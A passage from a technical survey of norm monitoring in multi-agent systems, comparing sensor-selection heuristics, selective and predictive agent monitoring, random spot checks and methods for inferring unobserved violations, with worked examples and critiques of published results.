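Suppose m4 cost 8 and the norm for drivers leaving A had a penalty of 20. Both heuristics would first choose m1 and m3, at a total cost of 7. Norm Independence would then try to add m5, but its cost of 6 would bring the total to 13, over the budget of 11. Add and Update would instead add m2, the only sensor still needed to check the other norm. Since m2 costs 4, Add and Update would check both norms within the budget.

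At the original prices, however, Add and Update also fails. It first buys m4 or m5, because each is the cheapest way to check one norm. It then has 5 left but needs at least 6 to check the other norm. It ends with a utility of 10 when 20 was possible, because it chose its first monitor without accounting for the one that both norms could share.

Krzisch and colleagues tested the heuristics on automatically generated norms and monitors in eight domains from automated planning research. Their main domain was drink-driving, and the others included logistics, stacking blocks and moving through a grid. They compared the heuristics with exhaustive search and with a naive method that ranks monitors by how many norms each can partially detect, ignoring costs and penalties.

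Exhaustive search soon became impractical, and the chart of its running time, which has a limit of 60 seconds, stops at about 30 norms. Add and Update solved problems with almost 300 norms in under a second. The greedy step's running time grows linearly with the number of norms, but the list of suitable sets can become very long because, in the worst case, every combination of monitors can check every norm.

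Krzisch and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the utility of each selection by that of the best one, using problems that exhaustive search could finish within 30 seconds. Both heuristics did better than the naive method. Add and Update was the more accurate heuristic in almost every domain, with a large lead in the drink-driving and robby domains. It matched the optimum in depots, gripper and logistics, although exhaustive search could finish only a few small problems there. The ranking was the same on larger problems, where they could compare the heuristics only with a hypothetical monitor that checks every norm regardless of budget.

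The naive method's poor result is a reason for caution about partial credit in general, but it does not directly test Criado's algorithm, which accounts for cost and counts duplicated information only once. The experiments also made the task easier by assuming that a monitor observing a state always sees the actions agents take from it. This assumption rules out the problem in the ten-room example, where a builder can cover the conditions but leave the forbidden action unobserved.

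### The dispute between the two approaches

Each side has criticised the other. In *A Practical Resource-Constrained Norm Monitor*, Krzisch and colleagues responded to a two-page abstract, Criado (2017). They acknowledged that its norms were more expressive than theirs, but objected that it had no experiments, no proven guarantee for the algorithm, and no consideration of whether the selected sensors could monitor any norm. The second objection is wrong as worded, because the abstract does state the guarantee of ½(1 − 1/e). The last is the most serious, because the guarantee covers only the coverage score, and the ten-room example shows that a set of sensors can get the best score and still detect nothing. Criado's 2018 paper added experiments and the grades of detectability, but kept coverage as the quantity to maximise.

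In that paper, Criado replied that Krzisch and colleagues offer no guarantee about the quality of their solutions, handle a narrower range of norms, assume that agents never act at the same time, and do not test their monitors while agents are acting. These points are fair. Add and Update relies on penalty per unit of cost and has no second pass, so a norm with a penalty of 2 and a cost of 1 can exclude one with a penalty of 100 that needs the whole budget of 100. Criado also says that Krzisch and colleagues select monitors "based on just their costs or their observation capabilities", but both of their heuristics use the penalties too.

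Neither group reports running the two algorithms on the same problems. Both are fast, so a builder could do this quickly. It would be sensible to compare the total importance of the norms that each selection makes detectable, since the monitor is meant to detect violations of those norms.

### Weighting norms by importance

The basic value formula treats every norm as equally important. In an appendix, Criado replaces it with a weighted average:

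v(S) = Σ importance(n) × cover(S, n) / Σ importance(n)

The weights are fixed, so diminishing returns and the guarantees still hold, but weighting does not solve the problem of partial credit. Suppose the owner of the smart home cares mostly about the window and gives n3 an importance of 10, against 1 each for n1 and n2. Package r1 then scores 0.72 and r2 scores 0.28, so the algorithm still selects r1. With r1, the monitor can check only n1 and n2, which carry 2 of the 12 units of importance, or 17%. The owner might misread the score of 0.72 as meaning that the monitor can handle most of what matters.

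A norm's importance also doesn't indicate how often it will apply. The 2017 abstract weighted each norm by an estimate of the probability that it would apply, based on the share of available actions that bring about each relevant fact. In the smart home, one of the eight possible actions closes the window, so the estimate gives a closed window a probability of 1/8, although windows are usually closed. The 2018 paper omits this weighting. Records of how often each norm has applied would give better weights.

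### Allowing for sensor failure

Sensors sometimes stop working. Criado suggests multiplying the value of a selection by the probability that none of its packages fails:

∏ (1 − failure(r)) × v(S)

This can make an extra sensor look harmful, because the formula in effect gives the whole selection no value if any sensor in it fails. If r1 never fails and r2 fails 20% of the time, r1 alone is worth 2.67, while both together are worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. An owner with enough money for both would therefore not buy r2, even though r1 still works when r2, the window sensor, fails. The same happens whenever r2's failure rate is above 1/9.

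The value also no longer has diminishing returns. For example, a reliable selection might have a value of 10, and two packages might each add 1 to the coverage and fail half the time. Adding one package reduces the value to 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, a loss of 4.5. Adding the other as well reduces it to 0.25 × 12 = 3, a further loss of 2.5. Under diminishing returns, the second loss would have to be at least as large as the first.

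The guarantee therefore no longer holds, and the result can be very poor. Both greedy passes continue until no further package fits the budget. If the builder can afford one reliable package worth 10 and ten unreliable ones that each add 0.1 and fail half the time, the algorithm buys all eleven. Their value under the formula is 11 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.01, compared with 10 for the reliable package alone. Stopping as soon as the value falls would prevent this mistake but would not restore the proof.

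A better method weights each element by the probability that at least one working package reveals it. If failures are independent, this is one minus the product of the failure rates of the packages that reveal it. With r2 failing 20% of the time, the two packages together are worth 8/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 2.93, so buying r2 still helps. The method also accounts for the value of backup sensors, since two receivers that each fail 20% of the time leave a fact hidden only 4% of the time. Adding a package never lowers the total value, and returns still diminish, so the guarantee of 0.42944 applies again.

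Sensor failure also limits what a monitor can report. Criado points out that if a sensor may have been down, a missing signal no longer proves that nobody performed the action. Her monitor can then still report broken prohibitions and fulfilled obligations, but never broken obligations. When the most important norms are obligations, reliability may matter more than wider coverage.

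## Choosing which agents to watch, and when

Some monitors can change what they look at while the system runs. A camera can turn, an auditor can pull different files each day, and a network monitor can record one user's traffic and then another's. The budget limits how much these monitors can watch at once, and they have to choose their targets again at every step.

*Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016) studies a monitor that can watch only a fixed number of agents at a time. At each step, the monitor predicts what every agent could do next, ranks the agents by their chances of breaking or fulfilling a norm, and watches the highest-ranked ones.

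### Ranking agents by what they could do next

Their example is a file-sharing network with three users, u1, u2 and u3, and two files, f1 and f2. Users start a session, open a file, upload or download, close the file and end the session. The only norm forbids opening a file that another user already has open. At the start, u1 has no session, u2 has f1 open, and u3 has a session but no open file. The monitor knows all this but can watch only one user.

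It first lists every action that is consistent with what it knows about each user. It then computes two fractions. The interest factor is the share of an agent's possible actions that could violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation, given what the monitor knows. The confidence factor is the share that would certainly do so, because the monitor knows that the norm's condition holds. The rank is their product:

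R(agent) = confidence factor × interest factor

| User | Possible next actions | Violations among them | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | start a session | none | not ranked |
| u2 | upload to f1, download f1, close f1 | none | 0/3 × 0/3 = 0 |
| u3 | end the session, open f1, open f2 | open f1 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |

Since u1 has only one possible action, the monitor takes it for granted and records it without looking. It watches u3, sees u3 open f1, and reports a violation. (The paper gives u3's rank as 0.17, but 1/9 is about 0.11. The slip does not change the order.)

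The shortcut for u1 works only because the example leaves out the option of doing nothing. Criado and Such include that option in their experiments, so their agents always have more than one possible action.

The monitor updates its records after each step, and an agent it did not watch can fall in the ranking simply because that agent's state has become uncertain. In the example, the monitor did not watch u2, who may have closed f1, so its records no longer show whether u2 has the file open. User u2 now has six possible actions: the three from before, plus ending the session, opening f1 and opening f2. Only opening f1 would be a violation, so u2's rank is 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.03. User u1 now has a session and could end it, open f1 or open f2. Opening f1 would be a violation because u3 has it open, so u1's rank is 1/9 and the monitor watches u1.

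The rank also ignores what the monitor could learn from watching an agent. Suppose u3 had ended the session instead of opening f1. The monitor wouldn't know whether anyone had a file open, so no action would be a certain violation and neither u1 nor u2 would rank above 0. Watching u2 would still be useful, since an upload would prove that f1 was open and that the norm applied to everyone else.

Multiplying the two factors is questionable too. Suppose agents A and B each have ten possible actions. Two of A's are certain violations, while one of B's is a certain violation and five are doubtful. A's rank is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and B's is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the monitor watches B. But the monitor reports a violation only when it is sure that the norm applied. If all actions are equally likely, watching A leads to a report 20% of the time and watching B only 10%, unless other observations settle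 the doubtful cases. Criado and Such chose the product because it rises with both factors and is zero when either is zero. The confidence factor alone is also zero whenever the interest factor is, so it is worth testing as an alternative if the builder mainly wants verdicts.

The method needs no history of the agents' behaviour and assumes that all agents are equally likely to violate norms. If the monitor finds that some agents violate norms more often, it can weight their ranks accordingly, and it can do the same for important norms.

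Criado and Such offer two ways to predict actions. Full prediction searches for every combination of actions that all the agents could perform together without contradiction, which takes exponential time. Approximate prediction checks each agent separately, so it may list actions that could not happen at the same time. It takes time proportional to the number of agents, times the number of action types, times the number of ways to fill in an action's details, such as which file to open.

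### Prediction compared with random choice

Criado and Such tested the method against a monitor that picks agents at random. Their simulator created up to 100 agents, up to 20 actions and a random set of norms, and ran for 100 steps. Agents had different roles, each allowing at most about a tenth of the actions, and chose at random among the actions open to them.

A second test used more than 2,900 real laws from 51 US jurisdictions on when health departments may release identifiable data about patients with communicable diseases. Simulated doctors each had up to 100 patients. When a doctor received a request for data, they chose at random between checking the law and sending the data straight away.

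The table gives the share of violations that each monitor detected, using approximate prediction.

| Share of agents watched | Simulation: random | Simulation: predictive | Patient data: random | Patient data: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

Criado and Such summarise this as average relative gains of 57% and 32%. The predictive monitor was ahead by an average of about 19 percentage points in the simulation and about 16 with the patient data. Its relative advantage was greatest when it could watch few agents. At a ratio of 20% in the simulation, it detected twice as many violations as random choice.

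With the patient data, random choice detected violations in proportion to the share of doctors it watched. In the simulation it did worse, because a monitor that sees a forbidden action can't identify it as a violation if it has lost track of whether the norm applies. The patient-data monitor probably avoided this problem because which law applies depends on the state, the disease and the reason for the request, not on what other doctors have just done.

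Full prediction was feasible only with up to five agents, where it detected 11% more violations than approximate prediction. It did not finish in a reasonable time on the patient data. The approximate method therefore seems to detect only slightly fewer violations, although the paper doesn't report how long either method took.

### Moving sensors compared with fixed ones

In her 2018 paper, Criado tested whether moving observation is better than choosing good sensors once and leaving them in place. The simulations compare four monitors with the same budget:

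- The fixed monitor buys sensor packages by coverage, using the greedy algorithm, and keeps them.
- The moving monitor predicts the agents' actions at every step, using the 2016 method, and switches to the affordable packages that should reveal the most violations and fulfilments.
- The most-sensors monitor buys the cheapest packages first, to get as many as possible.
- The exhaustive monitor tries every affordable selection and keeps one that detected the most in that run.

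The exhaustive monitor chooses with hindsight, so no real monitor could match it reliably. Many norms never came into play in a given run, and hindsight let the exhaustive monitor skip the sensors for those. As a result, its selections in the small settings made only 84% of norms at least partially detectable even when the budget covered every package, while the fixed monitor's made all of them detectable.

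Large settings had 10 to 50 packages and 100 agents, and small ones had 5 to 10 packages and 5 agents. The exhaustive monitor ran only in the small settings. Criado generated the facts, actions, norms and packages at random, and the agents chose their actions at random. She varied the budget, then the numbers of packages, norms, facts and actions, with 1,000 runs per experiment.

Another set of experiments, also with 1,000 runs each, used four domains from a collection of planning problems: arranging blocks into words, moving through a grid, breaking into a computer network, and logistics. Here a single agent used a planning program to pursue goals over 50 steps, receiving a new goal whenever it reached one. The norms and packages were still random.

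The ranges in the paper's closing summary differ slightly from those it reports for the individual experiments. The table shows both, and all percentages are relative.

| Fixed monitor compared with | Individual experiments | Closing summary |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensors: detections | 7–16% more in random settings, 7–12% more in planning domains | 7–29% more |
| Exhaustive: detections | 89% as many | 83–89% as many |
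| Moving, random settings: detections | 1–4% fewer when the budget varied | 1–8% fewer |
| Moving, planning domains: detections | 17–114% more | 17–117% more |
| Moving: computing time | 71–94% less when the budget varied | 77–94% less |

The wider range for the moving monitor in the summary may come from the other experiments. When the number of packages varied, the fixed monitor detected 92–94% as many violations as the moving one, with time savings of 66–88%. When the number of facts varied, it detected 93–98% as many, with time savings of 68–85%. When the number of actions varied, its time savings were 52–90%.

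In the random settings, moving the sensors helped very little. When the budget varied, the difference between the two monitors was not statistically significant. The gap also narrowed as norms were added, since almost any sensor will detect something when there are hundreds of norms. With many possible actions, the moving monitor's predictions got worse and the fixed monitor overtook it. The moving monitor was sometimes faster when there were many norms, but only in the small settings.

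The fixed monitor had a much clearer advantage in the planning domains. In three of the four, all except network intrusion, the moving monitor did noticeably worse than both the fixed monitor and the one that bought the most sensors. Criado explains that the moving monitor could not predict the agent's next action, because almost every action was possible at each step in these domains, and that it also lost a whole class of verdicts by moving its sensors.

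### Verdicts about actions that did not happen

Criado's monitor reports that an agent broke an obligation or obeyed a prohibition only if it can rule out that the agent performed the action at any point while the norm applied. A sensor that was elsewhere for part of that time cannot rule this out.

Suppose the smart home's air conditioner runs from two until four, and a movable sensor watches the window until three and the front door after that. If somebody opens the window at half past two, the monitor can report a violation. If nobody opens it before three, the monitor has to report "unknown", because somebody may have opened it between three and four.

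A few gaps are enough to make these verdicts rare. If a monitor watches an action at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, the chance that it watches for all k steps of a norm's duration is

pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and k = 10, this probability is about 11%. The same monitor has an 80% chance of seeing a forbidden action that occurs once. Criado and Such (2016) set even stricter rules for negative verdicts, requiring the monitor to know what every agent did at that step.

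The score in the four-way comparison includes fulfilments, so the moving monitor loses points for every kept prohibition it cannot confirm. That probably lowered its score more in the planning domains, where there was only one agent and many prohibitions would have expired without the agent performing the forbidden action. With 100 agents acting at random, at least one is more likely to perform it. A builder who only needs to catch forbidden actions may find moving sensors more useful than the planning results suggest, but Criado does not report separate figures for that case.

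There are two ways to check obligations with movable sensors. The monitor can leave a sensor in place from the moment an obligation starts to apply until its deadline, and move only the others. Or the designer can word the obligation so that a single reading is enough to check it. For example, "the window must be closed at ten" needs only a reading at ten, whereas "close the window at some time before ten" requires watching all evening.

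### Random spot checks

The simplest way to move observation is to check at random. If the monitor checks each occasion with probability p, and an agent commits T violations, the chance of catching the agent at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

The term (1 − p)ᵀ is the probability that every violation goes undetected. The formula assumes that checks are independent of each other and of the agent's behaviour, and that a check always detects a violation if there is one.

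| Violations by the same agent | Caught at least once, checking 1% | Caught at least once, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 22 | 20% | 90% |
| 230 | 90% | almost 100% |

A 10% checking rate is therefore fairly good at finding persistent offenders but poor at finding single violations. It detects only 10% of violations, however often each agent offends, and an agent commits an average of nine undetected violations before it is caught. That may be acceptable for late reports or small overcharges, where the first catch leads to a correction, but not for a violation that does serious damage the first time.

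The same formula applies to a single violation that lasts for several steps. If somebody leaves a window open for ten steps when it should be shut, and the monitor has a 10% chance of checking it at each step, the monitor has a 65% chance of noticing.

Random checks also give an unbiased estimate of how common violations are, which a predictive monitor cannot easily do. If 100 randomly chosen cases out of 1,000 include 5 violations, the best estimate for the whole group is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. A predictive monitor watches the agents with the most opportunities to violate a norm, so the violation rate among the cases it sees tends to be higher than the rate among all cases.

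### Skipping observations without losing the verdict

With spot checks, some violations will go unseen. Grigore and Kiefer (2018), in *Selective Monitoring*, ask how many observations a monitor can skip without making a verdict any less likely. They are motivated by software that sends messages to a monitor as it runs. Developers usually switch such monitors off in finished products because they slow the program too much. Other tools monitor as accurately as possible within a fixed limit on this slowdown, whereas Grigore and Kiefer keep the accuracy fixed and minimise the number of observations.

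In this model, the program is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and each transition has a fixed probability. The rule is a finite automaton that reads the program's outputs and determines whether the run is faulty. After each observation, the monitor either gives a verdict or decides how many outputs to skip. A skipping policy is feasible if it reaches a verdict with the same probability as a monitor that observes every output. A policy's resource use is the expected number of observations before the verdict.

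If a delivery robot loads a parcel, drives for one step, and parks in either a permitted bay or a forbidden one, the monitor can look just once, when the robot parks, because the loading and driving are the same in both cases. If the robot stays in the bay, the monitor can look later. But if the robot leaves after one step and returns to the depot for the night, the monitor has to look while it is in the bay, because a robot at the depot looks the same whichever bay it used.

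The monitor in this example follows a procrastinating policy, skipping observations until one more skip could prevent it from reaching a verdict. Grigore and Kiefer prove that this policy is optimal, or arbitrarily close to optimal, for chains in which every output identifies the program's state. An algorithm can compute the policy in polynomial time. The policy depends on which transitions are possible but not on their exact probabilities, so the builder need not estimate how often the robot uses each bay.

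When a chain has hidden states, meaning that different states can produce the same output, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some feasible policy has an expected cost below a given threshold. This is true even if a monitor that observed everything would always reach a verdict. A norm monitor with partial sensors often faces hidden states, so it may have to use a skipping policy whose distance from the best one is unknown.

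Grigore and Kiefer applied their algorithm to 11 open-source Java projects. They checked the rule that a program must not call "next" twice on an iterator, which goes through a collection item by item, without calling "hasNext" in between. In over 90% of cases, analyzing the code before the program ran determined whether it would break the rule, so the monitor needed no observations. In the rest, the best policy needed about half as many observations as a monitor that watched everything until it reached a verdict. Project averages ranged from 41% to 59%, and individual monitors varied widely.

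Grigore and Kiefer calculated these figures from models of the programs, using randomly drawn transition probabilities, and did not measure how much faster the programs would run. The rule is also easy to check, since many methods do not use iterators and most of those that do are obviously correct. Whether people or independent agents comply with a norm will seldom be settled in advance like this, because nobody can inspect their code.

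Skipping also relies on a correct list of possible transitions. If the robot can leave the bay early but the model omits that transition, the monitor may check too late and fail to detect that it missed something. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) partly relaxes the need for an exact model by defining monitors for hidden Markov models in which each transition probability is specified only by a lower and an upper bound.

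Norm monitors often have to count repeated violations, but Grigore and Kiefer's monitor stops once it has a verdict on the run. To count violations, it would need to start again after each verdict, and the savings might then be smaller.

### Fixed, predictive or random

The choice between fixed and moving sensors depends mostly on the type of norm. Obligations with deadlines need continuous coverage, so fixed sensors are the natural choice for them. Fixed sensors also make sense where moving a sensor is impractical. Criado points out, for example, that a household cannot easily change its sensors once it has bought and installed them. In her simulations, fixed sensors needed fewer resources to run and performed nearly as well as moving ones even in the settings that suited moving ones best.

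Prediction is worth the computation when the monitor can easily switch between agents, the norms are mostly prohibitions, and the agents differ in what they can do next. The file-sharing network meets these conditions. If every agent can do almost anything at any time, there is little basis for ranking them, as in the planning domains.

Random checks need no model, so they can find violations that a predictive monitor would miss because its model leaves out the relevant action. A monitor with ten observations per step could use nine for the highest-ranked agents and one for an agent drawn at random from the rest. The random observations would also test the ranking. If they find violations at the same rate as the other nine, the ranking is no better than choosing agents at random.

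The simulations don't show how much of this would carry over to a real system. Apart from the patient-data laws, the norms were random, while real norms tend to cluster around the same few places and actions, which could make either fixed sensors or prediction more effective. All the observations were accurate, and neither paper counted the time a moving monitor needs to switch targets, such as for a camera to turn or an auditor to read a new file. A builder who can record everything for a week could replay the recording under each policy and count what each one misses.

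A replay would still treat the agents' behaviour as fixed. The simulated agents acted at random or followed a plan, and none changed its behaviour in response to the monitor. Real agents may learn which sensors are fixed and act elsewhere, or work out the ranking and keep their rank low until the monitor stops watching them. Random checks are harder to evade because agents who know the method still can't predict the next target, but whether the checks deter anyone depends on how often agents are checked and on the penalty.

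## Reaching a verdict when actions were not observed

Some actions will go unobserved however a builder chooses sensors and targets, so the monitor has to draw conclusions about them from what it did observe. Some monitors report only what must be true given those observations. Others estimate how likely a violation was, which lets them reach a verdict more often, but they will sometimes be wrong.

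### Keeping a record of what is known

Criado's monitor keeps a record of the facts it knows to be true or false at each time step. Any fact missing from the record is unknown. The record starts out complete, and the monitor updates it at every step:

1. It adds the preconditions of each observed action to the record of the current state.
2. It begins the record of the next state with the facts that its sensors read and the postconditions of the observed actions.
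3. It carries over every old fact that no unobserved action could have changed.
4. It leaves all other facts unknown.

To apply the third rule, the monitor checks each action that its sensors do not register. Such an action could have changed a fact if its postconditions contradict that fact and none of its preconditions contradicts the record.

Suppose the smart home has only the window package, r2. At the start the window is shut, the air conditioner is off and the thermostat is at its original setting. Somebody then switches on the air conditioner, which r2 does not register. The monitor can still infer that the window is shut, but not whether the air conditioner is on. It can also infer that nobody has moved the thermostat, because that requires a running air conditioner and it was off when the step began. (Criado's worked example leaves out the thermostat facts, although her rule preserves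 them.) One step later the thermostat's setting becomes unknown too, since the air conditioner may now be running.

Criado proves by induction that the record never contains a false fact. The initial record is correct, and each update adds only facts that the sensors read, that an observed action brought about, or that nothing could have changed. The proof assumes that only the listed actions change the state. If a timer switches off the air conditioner, the builder has to list the timer as an agent with its own action, or the record may come to contain a false fact.

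### The verdict rules

For each norm, the monitor also records whether the norm applies and whether anyone has performed the target action while it applied. A norm counts as applying once its activation condition certainly holds and its expiry condition certainly does not. The verdict depends on the type of norm.

| What the monitor has established | Prohibition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| The norm applied, and somebody performed the target action | violated | fulfilled |
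| The norm has expired, no target action appeared while it applied, and the sensors register that action | fulfilled | violated |
| Anything else | unknown | unknown |

Verdicts in the top row are sound because the monitor observed the action and its record contains only true facts. Those in the second row rest on the absence of a signal, which proves something only if the action would have produced one. Suppose a household member must close the window before ten, and the monitor has only the air-conditioner package, r1. Its record will be the same whether or not the person closes the window, so if it reported a violation, it would sometimes be wrong. With r2 installed, the absence of a signal by ten proves that nobody closed the window.

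The rules as printed contain a timing error. The monitor uses the state at one step to decide whether a norm applies at the next, so norms take effect and lapse one step late. For example, if the home has both packages and somebody switches off the air conditioner and opens the window at the next step, the monitor still treats n3 as in force and reports a violation. One step later it detects that n3 has expired and reports it fulfilled, because the entry it checks does not cover the final step. The soundness proof does not account for actions in that step. To fix these problems, implementers should make the monitor use the current state to decide whether a norm applies, and check the final step before giving a verdict on an expired norm.

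### Reconstructing unseen actions

With these rules alone, the monitor returns "unknown" in many cases that a person could work out. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such add a step where the monitor infers what the unobserved agents must have done. Their norms are simpler, with a condition but no expiry, and the monitor judges each time step separately. It can again reach a negative verdict only when every agent's action at that step is known.

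Their example has three robots in a building with six offices, a to f. No robot may move into an office that another robot occupies when the step begins. Cameras cover the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. Every robot moves at every step.

| Robot | Starting office | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | to b (on camera) | to c (on camera) |
| 2 | d | to a (unseen) | to e (unseen) |
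| 3 | e | to a (unseen) | to b (on camera) |

In the first step, robots 2 and 3 both enter office a, which robot 1 occupied when the step began. The cameras register neither move. (Robot 3's second move also breaks the rule, since robot 1 was in b, but a camera registers that one.)

The monitor can work out robot 3's first move from its second. Corridors lead from e to a, d and f, and the camera then shows robot 3 leaving a, so it must have moved from e to a. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor can determine exactly which forbidden action the robot performed.

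Robot 2 never appears on camera. The corridors from d lead only to offices a and e, which were both occupied. Robot 2 therefore broke the rule whichever office it entered, and this is a discovered violation even though the monitor cannot determine which office it was.

### Full and approximate reconstruction

Full reconstruction searches for every combination of actions by the unobserved agents that fits the records before and after the step, the observed actions and the background facts. One such fact is that a robot cannot be in two offices at once. If the consistent combinations are S₁ to Sₖ, the monitor accepts only the actions that appear in all of them:

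R = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ

Robot 3 moves to a in both of the example's combinations, while robot 2 moves to a in one and to e in the other. The intersection therefore contains only robot 3's move, which the monitor records as if it had been observed. This can also make negative verdicts possible, because the record may now include every agent's action.

In approximate reconstruction, the monitor considers each agent separately and lists the actions that agent could have performed. If only one is possible, the monitor adds it to the record and repeats the process in case the new information determines another agent's action. If several are possible and all are forbidden, it reports a discovered violation.

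The approximate method misses inferences that depend on considering several agents together. Suppose three unobserved robots have each gone to a different charger, because each charger holds only one robot. Two of them could have reached only charger 1 or 2, and the third could have reached charger 1, 2 or 3. The first two must have taken chargers 1 and 2 in some order, so the third took charger 3. Full reconstruction finds this, but the approximate method still lists three possible actions for the third robot.

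However, the full method as published does not report discovered violations, so it would miss robot 2's. A simple extension would report a violation whenever an agent's action is forbidden in every consistent combination.

Criado and Such give these worst-case running times, where |Ag| is the number of agents, |D| the number of action types and I the largest number of ways to fill in an action's details:

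- full reconstruction: O(|Ag|^(|D| × I))
- approximate reconstruction: O(|Ag|² × |D| × I)

Full reconstruction is exponential because it considers every combination of the unseen agents' actions. If each of k unseen agents has m possible actions, there are up to mᵏ combinations. The number of agents is the exponent here, so the printed bound seems to have its base and exponent swapped if I is the number of options for one agent. Five unseen robots with four moves each have 1,024 combinations, and 250 such robots have about 10¹⁵⁰. By the approximate bound, 250 robots would need about 250,000 basic steps.

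### How much reconstruction helps

Criado and Such compared both methods with a traditional monitor that uses only observed actions. They first simulated the office building with random corridors and cameras, and with robots that chose their moves at random. Each experiment had 100 runs of 100 steps. Large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots, and small ones had up to 10 offices and 5 robots.

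The table shows the percentage of violations detected. For the approximate method, the first number is identified violations and the second is discovered ones.

| Corridors with cameras | Large: traditional | Large: approximate | Small: traditional | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
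| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

Criado and Such report that approximate reconstruction increases the number of violations detected in large buildings by an average of 39%. The gain is largest where cameras are scarce, and with 20% coverage the monitor detects about twice as many violations. In small buildings, the approximate method detects slightly more violations than the full method because only the approximate method counts discovered violations.

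Another experiment varied the number of corridors and chose the number of cameras at random. With as many corridors as offices, a robot has almost no choice of where to go. In this case, approximate reconstruction in large buildings identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% for the traditional monitor. With the maximum number of corridors, approximate reconstruction detected 56% (49% identified and 7% discovered), compared with 42% for the traditional monitor. Reconstruction therefore helps most when agents have few options.

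The second simulator randomly generated agents, actions and norms, which included both obligations and prohibitions. It had up to 500 agents and 50 actions, and each experiment ran 1,000 times. When the monitor had a 20% chance of observing each action, it detected 18% of violations without reconstruction and 56% with the approximate method. In small settings with up to five agents, the traditional monitor detected 23%, the approximate method 37% and the full method 50%. Full reconstruction was clearly better here because some actions depended on what other agents did at the same time.

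Even when the monitor observed no actions, approximate reconstruction detected 44% of violations in the large settings, but the test conditions helped. The monitor always knew which agents had done nothing, and each agent role allowed at most about a tenth of the actions. If the monitor knew that an agent had acted and only one action was possible, it could infer that the agent had taken that action. Criado and Such argue that a monitor can realistically know whether an agent has acted in computer networks, where it can register that a machine sent data without being able to read it.

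The approximate method's advantage over the traditional monitor again shrank as the number of possible actions grew. In the large settings with 2 actions, the approximate method detected 98% of violations and the traditional monitor 53%. With 128 actions, the figures were 39% and 31%. The figures for discovered cases should be read with some caution, because in one row for fulfilments the identified and discovered shares add up to 103%, so they can't both be exact shares of the same total.

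### What reconstruction assumes

Reconstruction depends on an accurate list of possible actions. If the building had an unlisted corridor from d to b, robot 2 could have complied by moving to b, which was empty, but the monitor would still report a violation. The verdict on robot 2 also holds only if the robots have to move. If a robot may stay where it is, and the monitor cannot tell whether it did, robot 2 may have remained in d without breaking any rule. The verdict on robot 3 would still hold, because that robot started in e and later left a.

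The monitor also has to wait one step for each reconstruction, because it needs the next observations. If a robot disappears for three steps and then reappears, the published algorithm uses the sighting to reconstruct only the last unseen step. An auditor with the whole record could search through all three together. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) takes a related approach to records of business processes, using abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain the observations.

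### Waiting for missing messages

A delayed message may also fill a gap in the record when it arrives. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitor for systems whose messages may arrive late or not at all. The rules it checks can refer to both time limits and data values, such as a customer's name or a payment amount.

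In the later version of this work, *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), the record is a timeline with explicit gaps. When a message arrives about an event inside a gap, the monitor splits the gap into the time before the event and the time after it. The timeline always has at least one gap, because the monitor has no observations of the future.

*POLIMON* (2024) describes a tool based on this theory. The tool evaluates rules with strong Kleene logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. "A and B" is false if either part is false, and "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other part is unknown. In other cases, an unknown part can leave the whole statement unknown.

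Opening the window while the air conditioner is on violates n3. If the record shows that nobody opened the window at ten o'clock, there was no violation at that time, whether or not the air conditioner was on. If somebody did open it and the message about the air conditioner is late, the verdict is unknown until the message arrives, if it ever does.

The tool reports "violated" or "fulfilled" as soon as no later message could overturn that verdict, and "unknown" until then. Before reporting a broken obligation, the monitor must first rule out that a message about the required action is still on its way. One way to do this is to have each sensor number its messages, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing message.

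Kleene logic can return "unknown" even when the evidence settles the question. For robot 2, "it entered a" and "it entered e" are each unknown, so "it entered a or e" is also unknown, even though one of the two must be true. Reconstruction reaches a verdict here because it checks each possible case. A monitor can combine the two methods by waiting for late messages and then reconstructing whatever is still missing.

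Better sensors cannot supply all the missing information. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* uses the same three values for privacy policies, and notes that a machine may be unable to decide whether a statement about somebody's beliefs is true. If a policy lets a nurse share a file when she believes that a patient is in danger, the record of the disclosure does not show whether she complied, so someone has to ask her and enter the answer.

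### Estimating the chance of a violation

A probabilistic monitor gives an answer even when several explanations of the record remain possible. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, by Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, presents a method for monitors that skip some of a program's events to save computing time. The method uses the resulting incomplete record to estimate the probability that the program followed a rule.

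The method uses a hidden Markov model of the program, a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot observe. Each state produces visible events with fixed probabilities. A learning algorithm estimates these probabilities and the transition probabilities from complete records. The rule is a separate small automaton that tracks, for example, whether a command has no response yet.

The monitor tracks both together. Let α(i, m) be the joint probability of the events recorded so far, the program being in state i and the rule automaton being in state m. After a new event o, the monitor computes

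α′(j, n) = b(j, o) × Σ α(i, m) × A(i, j),

where A(i, j) is the probability of moving from program state i to j, and b(j, o) is the probability that state j produces event o. The sum covers all program states i and all rule states m from which event o leads to n. In a gap there is no event to use, so the monitor considers every possible event and weights each by its probability. If it does not know how many events are missing, it also averages over the possible lengths of the gap. The probability that the program kept the rule is the share of the total that falls on rule states that count as compliant.

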